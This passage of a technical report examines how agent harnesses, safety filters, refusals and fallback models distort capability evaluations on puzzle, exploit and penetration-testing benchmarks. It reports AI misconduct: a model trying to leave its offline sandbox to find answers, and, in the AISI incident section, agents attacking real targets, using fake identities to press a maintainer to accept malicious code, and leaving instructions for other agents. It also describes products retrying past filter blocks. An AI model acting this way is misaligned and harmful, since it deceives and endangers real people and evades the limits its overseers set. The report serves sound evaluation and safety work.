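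ARC Prize's case against custom harnesses also has less force for claims that a model can't do a task than it does for a leaderboard. In early tests, researchers built harnesses around three of the public games, and ARC Prize then tried them on the rest. On a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% in the plain harness and 97.1% in one from researchers at Duke. On another game it scored 0% in both. ARC Prize concluded that results from engineered harnesses are weak evidence of general intelligence, since the gains don't carry over to unfamiliar games. That is a good reason to keep them off its leaderboard. But the 97.1% shows that a 0% score reflected the harness on at least one game. The 0% on the other game doesn't establish inability either, since the model might have solved it with a different harness.

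An attacker doesn't need a harness that generalises, either. It is harder to decide how much human expertise an evaluator should build in. If the threat is a person with no security training, as in Goemans and colleagues' example, a harness full of an expert's strategies would make the model appear to have knowledge that came from the expert. But people publish their harnesses, and a novice can download one. It seems reasonable to include anything public and to report separately what an expert's additions contribute.

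The adapter has one drawback for safety work. In the Standard harness, everything the model carries from one turn to the next is text that an evaluator can read, but the adapter preserves opaque reasoning state that ARC Prize doesn't see. An evaluator who reads logs to find cheating or sandbagging might want to run both, basing the claim on the adapter's score and using the Standard runs to see how the model writes down its plans.

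### Adding a command line

The adapter restores the product's memory but none of its tools, so its score may still be lower than the product's. Jeremy Berman, a developer, ran Opus 5 in Claude Code and GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex on the 25 public games. He gave each agent a command for making moves and a log file of the game so far, with no code written for ARC. The sandbox had no internet connection. Opus 5 scored 96.2% and Sol scored 73.7%, according to 凤凰网's *Opus 5通关ARC-AGI-3！Harness正在变成捆住模型的绳子* (2026), a Chinese news report on his results.

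On the public games, Sol scored 13.3% in the official harness, 38.3% with OpenAI's memory settings and 73.7% in Codex. The Codex score was self-reported by a different tester, who ran the model at xhigh effort, while OpenAI's run with the memory settings used max. Even so, the memory settings account for only 25 of the 60 points between the official harness and Codex, which suggests that the shipped agent's other features matter a great deal for this model. With a command line, a model can write programs to do its searching. Opus 5 wrote 269 programs in one pass through the games, including working simulations of nine of the games.

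With Codex, Sol also tried to get out of the sandbox to look for answers online in seven of the 25 sessions, which an evaluator would have to investigate before using the 73.7%. Opus 5 never did this. The sandbox was offline, so the attempts probably gained Sol nothing, but an agent with an open connection might find solutions to public games.

*Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*, a post by Strands Agents, reports a still higher score. The vendor makes a toolkit for building agents and says that Opus 5 completed every level using that toolkit, compared with the model's official score of 30.16%. The post mentions 25 games, which is the size of the public set, whereas the official score comes from the 55 semi-private games, which ARC Prize runs itself. The two scores therefore differ in tasks as well as harness, and the post mentions no check by ARC Prize or anyone else.

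The team describes its harness as the minimal one that its customers use every day. That may well be true of the loop and the file tools, but the code the team shows also contains a prompt and an action format for ARC-AGI-3. It also follows the design of PRO-LONG, a research harness that ARC Prize had used for its own experiments with Astra. Under Chollet's rule, the team's harness would count as custom-made.

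None of this makes the claim implausible. Strands has published its code, Berman got nearly as high a score with Claude Code, and TNW reports that Opus 5 also completed every level in a harness from Nvidia. But high scores on the public games are weak evidence by themselves, and ARC Prize has released a program that gets 100% on them by replaying human play. Its policy is to verify an outside score only when the public and semi-private results agree within 15 points. To be verified, Opus 5 in the Strands harness would have to score about 85% on games the team has never seen.

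## Exploit-writing and penetration-testing tasks in general coding agents

An evaluator who checks a harness on bug fixes or puzzle games has to assume it would do as well on dangerous tasks. A few groups have tested this more directly by running general coding agents on offensive security work. In a September 2026 comparison on kernel exploits, Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in 31 of 70 attempts in Claude Code and 20 of 70 in OpenCode. In a July study of web penetration testing, GPT-5 in plain Codex scored about 10 points below the published result of a system built for that purpose.

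### Sonnet 4.6 on kernel exploits

*Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduced KEX-bench, a set of 25 Linux tasks and 20 Windows tasks. They draw on 40 known and patched vulnerabilities in operating-system kernels, the core software that controls a computer's memory and hardware. The agent must produce a specified effect in an isolated virtual machine, and a program checks for exactly that effect, so a crash doesn't count. The tasks stop well short of taking over a machine. Each comes in two versions, with and without an example program the agent can adapt.

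In the Sonnet 4.6 comparison, Claude Code and OpenCode had the same prompt, tools, tasks, model provider and limit on tool calls. The comparison excludes the Windows tasks without an example, where the prompts or providers differed and both agents failed all 20.

| Condition | Tasks | Claude Code | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux, no example | 25 | 7 | 4 |
| Linux, with example | 25 | 19 | 10 |
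| Windows, with example | 20 | 5 | 6 |
| Total | 70 | 31 | 20 |

Claude Code alone succeeded in 17 of the 70 cases and OpenCode alone in 6, which gives p = 0.035 on the exact McNemar test. The evidence is a little weaker than that, because the 25 Linux tasks each appear twice and the test treats all 70 results as independent.

Nearly all of the gap comes from the Linux tasks with an example, where Claude Code alone solved 10 tasks and OpenCode alone solved one (p = 0.012). In the other two conditions together, Claude Code succeeded 12 times and OpenCode 10. Most of the Linux gap comes from one of the four task types, where Claude Code solved six of nine tasks and OpenCode none. On the other 16 Linux tasks, Claude Code solved 13 and OpenCode 10.

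Jang and colleagues also ran Codex with GPT-5.4 five more times on the Linux tasks with an example, and it solved between 8 and 13 of the 25 each time. This range suggests that a gap of three tasks could easily be chance and a gap of nine probably isn't, although it comes from a different agent and model.

The researchers switched off the agents' own command line, file editing and web search, and supplied the benchmark's tools instead. The comparison therefore mostly tests the products' instructions, memory and control of the agent loop. Claude Code, for example, might score higher or lower than 31 with its normal tools.

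### Why an equal call limit is not neutral

The researchers then looked at the ten Linux tasks that only Claude Code had solved with an example. Each attempt had a limit of 200 tool calls.

| On those ten tasks | Claude Code | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | 878 | 1,800 |
| Attempts to run a program | 48 | 160 |
| File reads and searches | 395 | 1,196 |
| Tasks where it reached the final check | 10 | 5 |
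| Tasks that ended at the call limit | 0 | 6 |

OpenCode made more calls than Claude Code but achieved less. Jang and colleagues suggest that Claude Code was better at turning the results of its attempts into something it could submit to the checker, though they say these measurements don't establish the cause. The choice of tasks also exaggerates the contrast, because the researchers selected tasks on which Claude Code succeeded and OpenCode failed. A successful run can stop early, whereas a failing run often continues, so OpenCode would probably have made more calls on these tasks even if the two harnesses were equally efficient.

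An equal call limit favours the harness that gets more done per call. Here, the 200-call limit stopped OpenCode on six tasks and Claude Code on none, so Sonnet 4.6 might have solved some of those six in OpenCode with more calls. If it had solved all six, Claude Code's lead would have been 19 to 16, and the discordant tasks would have split 4 to 1 (p = 0.375). That is the extreme case, but the limit could account for the statistical significance of the result.

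Nobody reran those six tasks with a higher limit, but the researchers reran five failed Windows tasks in Codex with GPT-5.4. They raised the limit from 300 to 600 calls, told the agent more firmly to persist and restarted it automatically. One task succeeded at call 317, and the other four still failed at 600. Because the instructions changed too, the extra calls may not fully explain the success.

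Vats and Golev capped Goose and OpenHands-SDK at 40 turns but could not cap OpenCode's turns through Harbor, and between 12% and 29% of its runs went past 40. They also warn that each harness defines a turn differently, and that one turn may contain several model calls.

An evaluator can set a generous limit and record calls, tokens and cost throughout each run. They can then use the logs to calculate what each harness would have scored under any smaller budget and whether the ranking depends on the budget.

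### Codex against purpose-built penetration testers

Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary (2026), in *Baselines Before Architecture*, asked how much specialised security harnesses add to a general coding agent. They used the XBOW benchmark, which has 104 deliberately vulnerable web applications, each hiding a secret string that the agent must recover. They planted a new random string for every run so that a model couldn't recite one from memory. They ran GPT-5 through the whole benchmark twice in each of three agents, Codex, OpenCode and Pi, at medium reasoning effort and with a limit of $0.75 per task.

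| Agent | First pass | Second pass | Solved in either | Solved in both | Cost per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 70 | 70 | 81 | 59 | $27.71 |
| OpenCode | 57 | 54 | 67 | 44 | $11.93 |
| Pi | 58 | 46 | 65 | 39 | $12.00 |

Codex's first-pass leads over OpenCode (p = 0.015) and Pi (p = 0.023) are statistically significant. The researchers point out that Codex may have benefited from running a model made by the same company.

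The other two agents gave up sooner. A failed attempt cost $0.17 on average in OpenCode and $0.51 in Codex, so the spending limit can't have stopped OpenCode often. On the kernel tasks, though, OpenCode tended to run until the limit. Both the model and the tasks differed between the two tests, so an evaluator can't assume that a harness will keep the same weakness from one test to the next.

The number of tool calls was also a poor measure of how much work each agent did in these runs. Over the two passes, Codex made 5,077 calls and OpenCode 5,259, but Codex processed 184 million tokens, nearly twice OpenCode's 96 million.

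The researchers then compared Codex's results with the published scores of two security systems that used the same or nearly the same model. MAPTA divides the work among three agent roles. PentestGPT V2 adds 38 specialised tools, a memory system and a method for searching possible plans.

| Security system | Model | Published score | Codex, average pass | Codex, solved in either pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
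| MAPTA | GPT-5 | 76.9% | 67.3% | 77.9% |
| PentestGPT V2 | GPT-5.2 | 85.0% | 79.8% | 88.5% |

The fair comparison is with Codex's average pass, since the last column gives Codex two tries at every task. The specialised systems beat that average by 9.6 and 5.2 points. But the researchers did not rerun either specialised system, the budgets differed, and the tasks weren't identical because the researchers had to repair about 40 of the 104 applications.

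Chance could also plausibly explain MAPTA's ten-task lead, since Codex's own two passes gave different results on 22 tasks. If MAPTA and Codex had also differed on 22 tasks, MAPTA would have won 16 and Codex 6, which gives p = 0.052. MAPTA's published score is still a warning to evaluators using a plain Codex set-up that GPT-5 can probably do somewhat better.

MAPTA was cheaper too, at $0.21 per task against $0.27 for Codex. The reported median for PentestGPT V2 was $0.18, which isn't comparable with Codex's average of $0.49 because expensive failures raise an average more than a median.

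Adding security advice to the prompt did not help. In tests by Dhakal and colleagues, Codex solved 64 and 58 tasks in two passes with a detailed security prompt, and 60 and 68 with a version that replaced the system prompt. Default Codex solved 70 in each pass and cost less than either. Changing the model helped far more, as unmodified Codex with GPT-5.5 solved 96 tasks in each pass. It had a higher limit of $5 per task, but it solved 89 of the tasks for $0.75 or less.

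*Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)* (Mayoral-Vilches, Balassone and colleagues, 2026) tested a model from the security company Alias Robotics on 33 tasks from Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag challenges. The model solved 15 tasks in Claude Code, 15 in Codex and 7 in CAI, the company's own security framework. Only CAI was limited to 100 turns and $10 per run, so its lower score doesn't show that its design is weaker. Claude Code ran 8,370 commands to Codex's 3,437 and cost three times as much ($5,122 against $1,713). It would probably have solved fewer tasks than Codex under a tight limit on commands.

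### Short challenges and a live network

Harnesses that perform similarly on short security tasks can score very differently on long ones. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested agents and ten human professionals on a university network of about 8,000 machines, with the university's permission and with staff watching throughout. They scored each participant on the difficulty and severity of the vulnerabilities found. GPT-5 scored 53.2 in ARTEMIS (a harness the researchers built for the purpose), 38.6 in Codex and 19.4 in CyAgent (a simpler research harness). Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4, refused the task.

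On Cybench, GPT-5 solved 48.6% of the tasks in ARTEMIS and 45.9% in CyAgent, a difference that Lin and colleagues attributed to chance. On the live network, however, CyAgent scored little more than a third as much as ARTEMIS, so an evaluator who had compared the two harnesses only on Cybench would have wrongly concluded that CyAgent was good enough.

The researchers attribute this to the length of the work. ARTEMIS splits a long job into sessions, summarises its progress and resumes. It ran for 16 hours, of which they scored the first ten, while Codex declared itself finished in under 20 minutes. The live test ran each configuration once on one network, so the exact scores mean little, but stopping that early in a ten-hour test is a harness weakness that a short challenge can't reveal.

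### Does parity on software tasks carry over?

Dhakal and colleagues give a reason to think so for web applications, where much of the work is writing and revising scripts. Their results fit this, since Codex beat OpenCode by 12 to 15 points with GPT-5. Codex also beat OpenCode by 10 points with GPT-5.4 on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce scientific results.

The kernel results only partly support carry-over from software tasks. On CORE-Bench, Claude Code led OpenCode by 8 points with Opus 4.5 and 10 points with Opus 4.6. On the kernel tasks with Sonnet 4.6, it led by 36 points in one condition and 12 in another, but trailed by 5 in the third. A software comparison would have predicted the overall winner but not the size of the gap. Neither study also ran its agents on a software benchmark, so comparisons like these mix different models and dates.

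*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a direct test because it gave agents both software and attack tasks on the same 40 vulnerabilities. The agent repairs the flaw in the patching task, which is ordinary software work, and has to show that it can use the flaw in the exploit task. Agents had up to three attempts.

| Agent | Patching | Exploiting |
|---|---|---|
| Codex with o3 | 90% | 47.5% |
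| Codex with o4-mini | 90% | 32.5% |
| Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 87.5% | 57.5% |
| The researchers' own agent, with five different models | 35–60% | 37.5–67.5% |

The products were far ahead on patching but not on exploiting. The best exploit score, 67.5%, came from the researchers' simple agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. That was 10 points above Claude Code, which the same agent trailed by at least 27 points on patching. The simple agent was limited to 50 model calls, a limit the products didn't have. The 10-point lead is only four tasks and the reasoning settings may have differed, so it doesn't establish that the simple agent was better at exploits, but the products' large lead on patching clearly did not carry over. This may be partly because models decline exploit tasks more often than patching tasks.

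In that case, a software comparison would have wrongly suggested that the simple agent was behind on attacks. The reverse error is more dangerous for an inability claim, because the harness keeps up on software but falls behind on attacks. OpenCode on the Linux kernel tasks is the nearest example, and CyAgent shows that a harness can also keep up on short security tasks but fall behind on long ones.

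*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) suggests that this is a general problem. It measures how similarly different harnesses rank the same models on a benchmark, where 1 is perfect agreement. The estimates range from 0.15 on a web-browsing benchmark (95% interval 0.004 to 0.58) to 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard (0.63 to 0.95). The harness's effect therefore depends heavily on the tasks, so an evaluator who tests a harness against a product should include some of the hazardous tasks themselves, both short and long.

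## Safety filters, refusals and fallback models in product agents

A low score on a dangerous task may only mean that the model refused or was blocked. In the live-network test, Claude Code running Sonnet 4 refused the task, so the result didn't measure the model's skill. Safety filters also interrupt ordinary programming work, and they don't always affect a product and an evaluation harness equally, which can make the harness look better or worse than it is.

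### Refusals, blocks and fallbacks

In a model refusal, the model itself declines the task. Developers train models to do this, and some refuse far more often than others. In *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents*, Jones, Dziemian and colleagues (2026) ran eight models in Codex on 20 simple hacking exercises, five times each. The targets were practice servers that appeared under the addresses of real websites. Nemotron Super 120B refused 3% of attempts, Gemini 3.1 Pro 13% and Claude Opus 4.5 85%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.1 Codex refused every time.

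A provider block comes from a filter outside the model, which the company serving the model uses to screen requests and replies and stop those it flags. Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026), in *BioSecBench-Refusal*, separated blocks from model refusals by looking for the standard message or code that each provider returns for a block. They gave agents 107 biology tasks, including 61 routine analyses adapted from published research and 46 fictional requests that concealed a hazard. On the routine tasks, OpenAI's filter blocked 40% of GPT-5.5's attempts, and the model itself declined another 4%. The 4% may understate the model's own caution, because the model has no chance to refuse a blocked request.

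With a fallback, the provider passes a flagged request to a different model, usually a weaker one, and the work continues. Anthropic does this with Claude Fable 5, whose flagged requests went to Claude Opus 4.8 when Fable 5 launched.

Refusals and blocks usually make a task count as a failure, which lowers the score of the harness where they occur. They can be more misleading when they occur in both harnesses. If Sonnet 4.5 refused all of those hacking exercises in both Codex and an evaluator's own harness, both scores would be zero, with no discordant tasks. The gap and its standard error would also be zero, so the evaluator's harness would pass a non-inferiority test with any margin, although neither run had tested the model's hacking ability.

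The most basic rule of a paired run is that both harnesses use the same model, and a fallback breaks it. The evaluator may be comparing Fable 5 in one harness with a mix of Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 in the other. This can easily happen by accident, because the response to a flagged request depends on how the user reaches the model. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Claude apps switch to the Opus model automatically and notify the user. The API that most evaluation harnesses call blocks the request by default and returns a reason, though a developer can turn on the fallback. The same request can therefore produce an answer in the product and an error in the harness. The evaluator has to use the same rule for flagged requests in both runs and record which model answered each request.

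### Blocks on ordinary command-line tasks

Safety filters interrupt agents on Terminal-Bench even though it is not a benchmark of dangerous tasks. The best record of this comes from Boundary-Bench, which tests agents under corporate security restrictions. Davidovich and colleagues at Accomplish AI ran each of twelve models through all 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1 three times under each of three security settings, for 801 trials per model. Five of the models ran into filter blocks.

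| Model and product | Trials with a block | Trials the block ended |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 43 | 18 |
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 39 | 39 |
| Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code | 7 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 in Claude Code | 7 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code | 2 | 2 |

In 38 of Opus 5's 39 blocked trials, the message cited a cybersecurity topic and pointed to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which lets users apply for fewer restrictions. Claude Code did not retry after any block, so each one ended the trial.

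When OpenAI's filter blocks a request, Codex reconnects and sends it again. This often works because the filter is inconsistent, stopping some attempts at a task and letting identical ones through. In 25 of Sol's 43 blocked trials, the retry succeeded and the agent ran to the end, and 23 of those trials passed. If Codex had given up at the first block, as Claude Code did, Sol would probably have lost most of those 23 passes, lowering its pass rate over the 801 trials by up to 2.9 percentage points. An evaluator who compared Codex with a harness that never retries could mistake the benefit of retrying for better elicitation. The wrapper that runs Claude Code in Inspect also retries after a refusal, so Claude Code may score differently inside and outside Inspect.

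All 98 blocked trials fell on 16 of the 89 tasks. Every Claude model in the study refused one of these, a protein-design task called protein-assembly. Another involves breaking an old cipher. The blocks seem to depend on a task's subject, regardless of its purpose, and Wintermute and colleagues found the same in biology. Most of the 16 model-harness pairings they tested refused routine research more often than requests with a concealed hazard, probably because the routine tasks contained more alarming words.

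Blocks had a modest effect on Terminal-Bench totals. With no security restrictions in place, they caused at most six failures among any one model's 267 trials, or 2.2 points. That is still a large part of a 5-point margin, and with some models it is more than half of Claude Code's lead over Terminus 2.

Security settings may also affect how often a filter fires. Opus 5 had 8 blocked trials with no restrictions, 20 when it ran without administrator rights and 11 under the strictest setting. Twelve of the 20 came on tasks that require privileged operations, where an agent that keeps trying to get past a denied permission might resemble an attacker. The counts are small, though, and the other four models showed no such pattern. Giving both harnesses the same permissions keeps any such effect from skewing the comparison.

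### Two models behind Fable 5's score

Davidovich and colleagues left Anthropic's fallback switched on for Fable 5, since that is what an organisation using the model would get. Their gateway recorded which model answered each request, and Opus 4.8 answered 29.9% of them. It answered at least one request in 27.6% of the 801 trials and every request in 12.9%. On protein-assembly, Opus 4.8 was already answering every request when it refused too.

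Anthropic reports a lower fallback rate on the same benchmark, 20.9% of trials. Its runs used mini-SWE-agent, while Accomplish AI's runs used Claude Code and placed two-thirds of the trials under security restrictions. Some harnesses may trip the filters more often, for instance because their prompts are longer or they issue different commands, but neither group tested this. The filters also change over time, so a fallback rate from June is a poor guide to a run in September. Anthropic prioritized broad coverage over precision to launch Fable 5 sooner, and said it would make the filters more precise later. It revised the filter that covers work on building frontier AI models within two days of publishing the system card.

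The system card also shows how much the filters reduce performance, because Mythos 5 has the same weights as Fable 5 but lacks the added filters. Anthropic offers Mythos 5 only to vetted partners.

| Benchmark | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 95.5% | 95% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 80.3% | 80% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88% | 84.3% |
| ProgramBench | 84–93% | Not reported |

The filters made almost no difference on SWE-bench. On Terminal-Bench, Fable 5 scored 3.7 points lower than Mythos 5. If the flagged fifth of trials accounts for the whole gap, the fallback model scored about 18 points lower on them than Mythos 5 would have. Some of the gap may be chance, since each score comes from 445 trials. In ProgramBench, an agent has to rebuild a program from its compiled form. Fable 5's cybersecurity filter blocks this task, so Anthropic did not report a separate score.

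Anthropic found that Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on tests of hacking ability, because the safety filter passes the work to Opus 4.8. If an evaluator used Fable 5's product score on those tests as the minimum score for the harness, the harness would only have to match Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model.

### Refused runs as failures or as missing data

The evaluator also has to decide how to score an attempt that a refusal or block cut short. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) counted these attempts as failures. The researchers ran models in a ReAct-style harness on the 39 hacking challenges of Cybench, three times each, and ended an attempt at the first refusal. Fable 5 refused all 117 attempts before using any tools and scored 0%. The researchers attribute the score to the safety filter and say it is not evidence that the model lacks the ability.

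Wintermute and colleagues left refused runs out of the pass rate in the part of their study where agents judged whether a request was acceptable. They reported refusals separately, as a share of all attempts.

Counting refusals as failures measures what a customer with an ordinary account would get. Excluding them is meant to measure the model's ability, but this works only if the refused tasks were about as hard as the others. Kassianik and colleagues' data can be used to check this, because they reran OpenAI's models after OpenAI verified their account for security work. The table's scores without refusals are calculated from the published counts.

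| Model | Refused attempts (of 117) | Refusals count as failures | Refusals left out | After verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 106 | 9.4% | 100% (11 of 11) | 87.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 39 | 65.8% | 98.7% (77 of 78) | 85.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 10 | 79.5% | 86.9% (93 of 107) | 72.6% |

Sol's score was 78 points below its verified score when refusals counted as failures, and 13 points above it when they were excluded. Sol succeeded in all 11 attempts without a refusal, so those challenges were probably easier than the rest. Terra's results show the same pattern on a smaller scale.

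The verified runs aren't a perfect reference, because something besides the filters seems to have changed. On a separate test of investigating security logs, the three models had refused nothing before verification, yet their scores fell by 12 to 14 points in the later runs. Kassianik and colleagues warn against attributing the differences to verification alone.

### Bounds on the unfiltered score

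An evaluator who can't switch the filters off can still work out the range in which the unfiltered score must lie. Suppose a filter flags 20% of trials and ends them, and the model succeeds in 85% of the rest. The successes make up 0.80 × 0.85 = 68% of all trials. If the model would have failed every flagged trial, its unfiltered score is also 68%. If it would have solved every one, its score is 68 + 20 = 88%. With f for the share of flagged trials and p for the success rate on the others, the bounds are

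p(1 − f) ≤ unfiltered score ≤ p(1 − f) + f.

The range is always as wide as the share of flagged trials. Leaving the flagged trials out gives 85%, which is correct only if the model would have solved them at the same rate as the others.

To claim that a model lacks an ability, the evaluator has to use the upper bound. With a fifth of the trials flagged, an observed score of 68% means the model's real ability could be as high as 88%. If the threshold for concern were 80%, the observed score would have to be below 60% to keep the upper bound under it. At 68%, the evaluator needs a run with the filters off to settle the question.

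The same uncertainty affects a paired run. If the product's unfiltered score lies between 68% and 88%, and the evaluator's harness scores 80% without filters, the harness could be anywhere from 12 points ahead of the product to 8 points behind. To be less than 5 points behind whatever happened on the flagged trials, the harness would have to score more than 83%, before any allowance for chance.

On Cybench, Sol's bounds before verification were 9.4% and 100%, which are too far apart to be useful. Fable 5's were 0% and 100%, and Terra's were 65.8% and 99.1%. Sol's and Terra's verified scores fall within their bounds, but Luna's verified score of 72.6% is below its bounds of 79.5% and 88%. The bounds assume that only the filter changes, and they don't account for chance differences between runs.

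Fallbacks need more care because a flagged trial still produces a result. In the invented example, if the fallback model solves half of the flagged trials, the product's reported score is 78%. An evaluator who knows which trials fell back can remove their results and recover the bounds of 68% and 88%. With only the total score and the fallback rate, the range is wider. Fable 5 scored 84.3% on Terminal-Bench with 20.9% of trials flagged, so its unfiltered score could be anywhere from 63.4% to 100%. The Mythos 5 run measured the unfiltered score at 88%.

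### Both harnesses with filters on and off

The most reliable fix is to run both the product and the evaluation harness twice, once with the filters on and once with them off. These invented scores illustrate possible results.

| | Filters on | Filters off |
|---|---|---|
| Product | 68% | 86% |
| Evaluation harness | 64% | 78% |

With the filters off, the harness scores 8 points below the product, so it doesn't draw out all of the model's ability. With the filters on, the gap is only 4 points, because the filters stop both agents on many of the same tasks. An evaluator who looked only at the filtered scores would think the harness was within a 5-point margin of the product.

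The worst mistake is to compare the harness with its filters off against the product with its filters on. An evaluator with special access may be tempted to do this by testing the unfiltered model in an in-house harness and taking the product's score from a public leaderboard. In the example, the harness then appears to beat the product by 10 points, because switching off the filters added 14 points to its score and hid the 8-point weakness.

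Comparing an unfiltered harness score with a filtered product score can exaggerate the gap between them, as the published Terminal-Bench scores for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 show. In mini-SWE-agent, the model scored 88% without safety filters (Mythos 5) and 84.3% with them (Fable 5). Its leaderboard score in Claude Code, with filters, was 83.1%. Mini-SWE-agent's lead is therefore 1.2 points when both scores are filtered, but almost 5 points when only Claude Code's is. Anthropic's account of its Terminal-Bench runs gives no score for Mythos 5 in Claude Code, so the two harnesses can't be compared without filters. If lifting the filters added 3.7 points there too, Claude Code would reach 86.8%, but filters may not affect the two harnesses equally. The leaderboard runs also used different infrastructure.

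The full design doubles the number of runs, but an evaluator can avoid most of the extra runs by repeating only the tasks where a filter fired in either harness. The evaluator should repeat every attempt at those tasks in both harnesses, because repeating only the blocked attempts would give more retries to the harness with more blocks. In Boundary-Bench, blocks affected 16 of the 89 tasks, though fallbacks may have affected more.

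A model can still refuse tasks when the provider's filter is off. Evaluators therefore need to check the transcripts of unfiltered runs for refusals, or use a version of the model that its developer has trained to refuse less.

### Who can test without filters

Ordinary customers get the filtered service. Accomplish AI had not joined OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme when it ran Boundary-Bench, so it met the blocks that any unverified organisation would meet. Kassianik and colleagues' account had passed the first tier of OpenAI's verification, but access to the specialised security model, gpt-5.5-cyber, requires a higher tier. Anthropic has a Cyber Verification Program and gives Mythos 5 to vetted organisations that defend critical software. When it released Mythos 5, it was also setting up a programme for vetted users in biology.

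These schemes normally apply to an account, so in a paired run the product and the evaluation harness should be subject to the same filters if they send their requests through the same verified account. Inspect's relay sends both sets of requests this way.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) can switch off the developers' cybersecurity filters entirely because it is one of their trusted testing partners.

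Developers can go further and remove the model's own tendency to refuse. Goemans and colleagues define inability as a lack of capability even without safeguards, and Anthropic's tests under its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's framework for managing catastrophic risks, broadly follow that approach. For Mythos 5, Anthropic used a "helpful-only" version, without the usual harmlessness safeguards, for expert red-teaming of chemical and biological risks, trials of how much the model helps people, and automated tests on known biological weapons. It used the finished model for the automated tests on novel weapons, because refusals were not a problem there. It also gives some outside evaluators versions without harmlessness training.

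On a small fraction of harmful or dual-use biology tasks, the helpful-only version still considered refusing or underperforming, though Anthropic doubts this changed the conclusions. It also came from an earlier stage of training than the finished model. Anthropic expected the two to be similarly capable but did not compare them directly. A paired run should use the same helpful-only version in both harnesses, or it will compare two snapshots of the model as well as two harnesses.

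Most academic evaluators have none of this access. They can match the filters between the two harnesses and report bounds, but they can't show how the harnesses compare on the tasks the filters block.

### AISI's July 2026 runs

Testing without filters also carries risks. In July 2026, while comparing two cyber ranges (simulated networks where an agent practises attacks), AISI ran seven models 122 times in total, with the developers' cybersecurity filters off and open internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 actions, across 10 of the runs, in which agents went beyond the test and targeted real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs.

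In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It created fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code, but a human reviewer rejected it. AISI's security monitoring noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, and staff shut down all the runs within an hour. AISI's investigation has found no resulting real-world harm. AISI disclosed the incident on 4 August, the same day a second testing organisation reported further cases, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

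AISI blames several features of the test: the task was hard, a faulty prompt in some runs led the agent to believe it could not succeed within the rules, and nobody had told the agents not to deceive people or use the open internet in this way. However, some agents broke the rules even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly. AISI does not report a matching set of runs with the filters on, so it is unclear how many of the 19 actions the filters would have prevented.

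The incident also shows how open internet access can spoil a paired run. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts and files. Later agents found and used them. The McNemar test and the non-inferiority test both treat tasks as independent, but here one attempt could help another. If the evaluator had run the product before the evaluation harness, the harness might have scored higher because of what the product left behind.

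AISI now plans tighter network controls on its cyber ranges, live monitoring that can block actions outside the test, and extra checks that each task has a legitimate solution. A list of approved websites would not be enough by itself. The strictest setting in Boundary-Bench allows only 205 domains, but one of them is GitHub, where the agent submitted its malicious code. For unfiltered runs on hazardous tasks, it would be safer to cut off the internet and give both harnesses the same offline copies of the tools they need.
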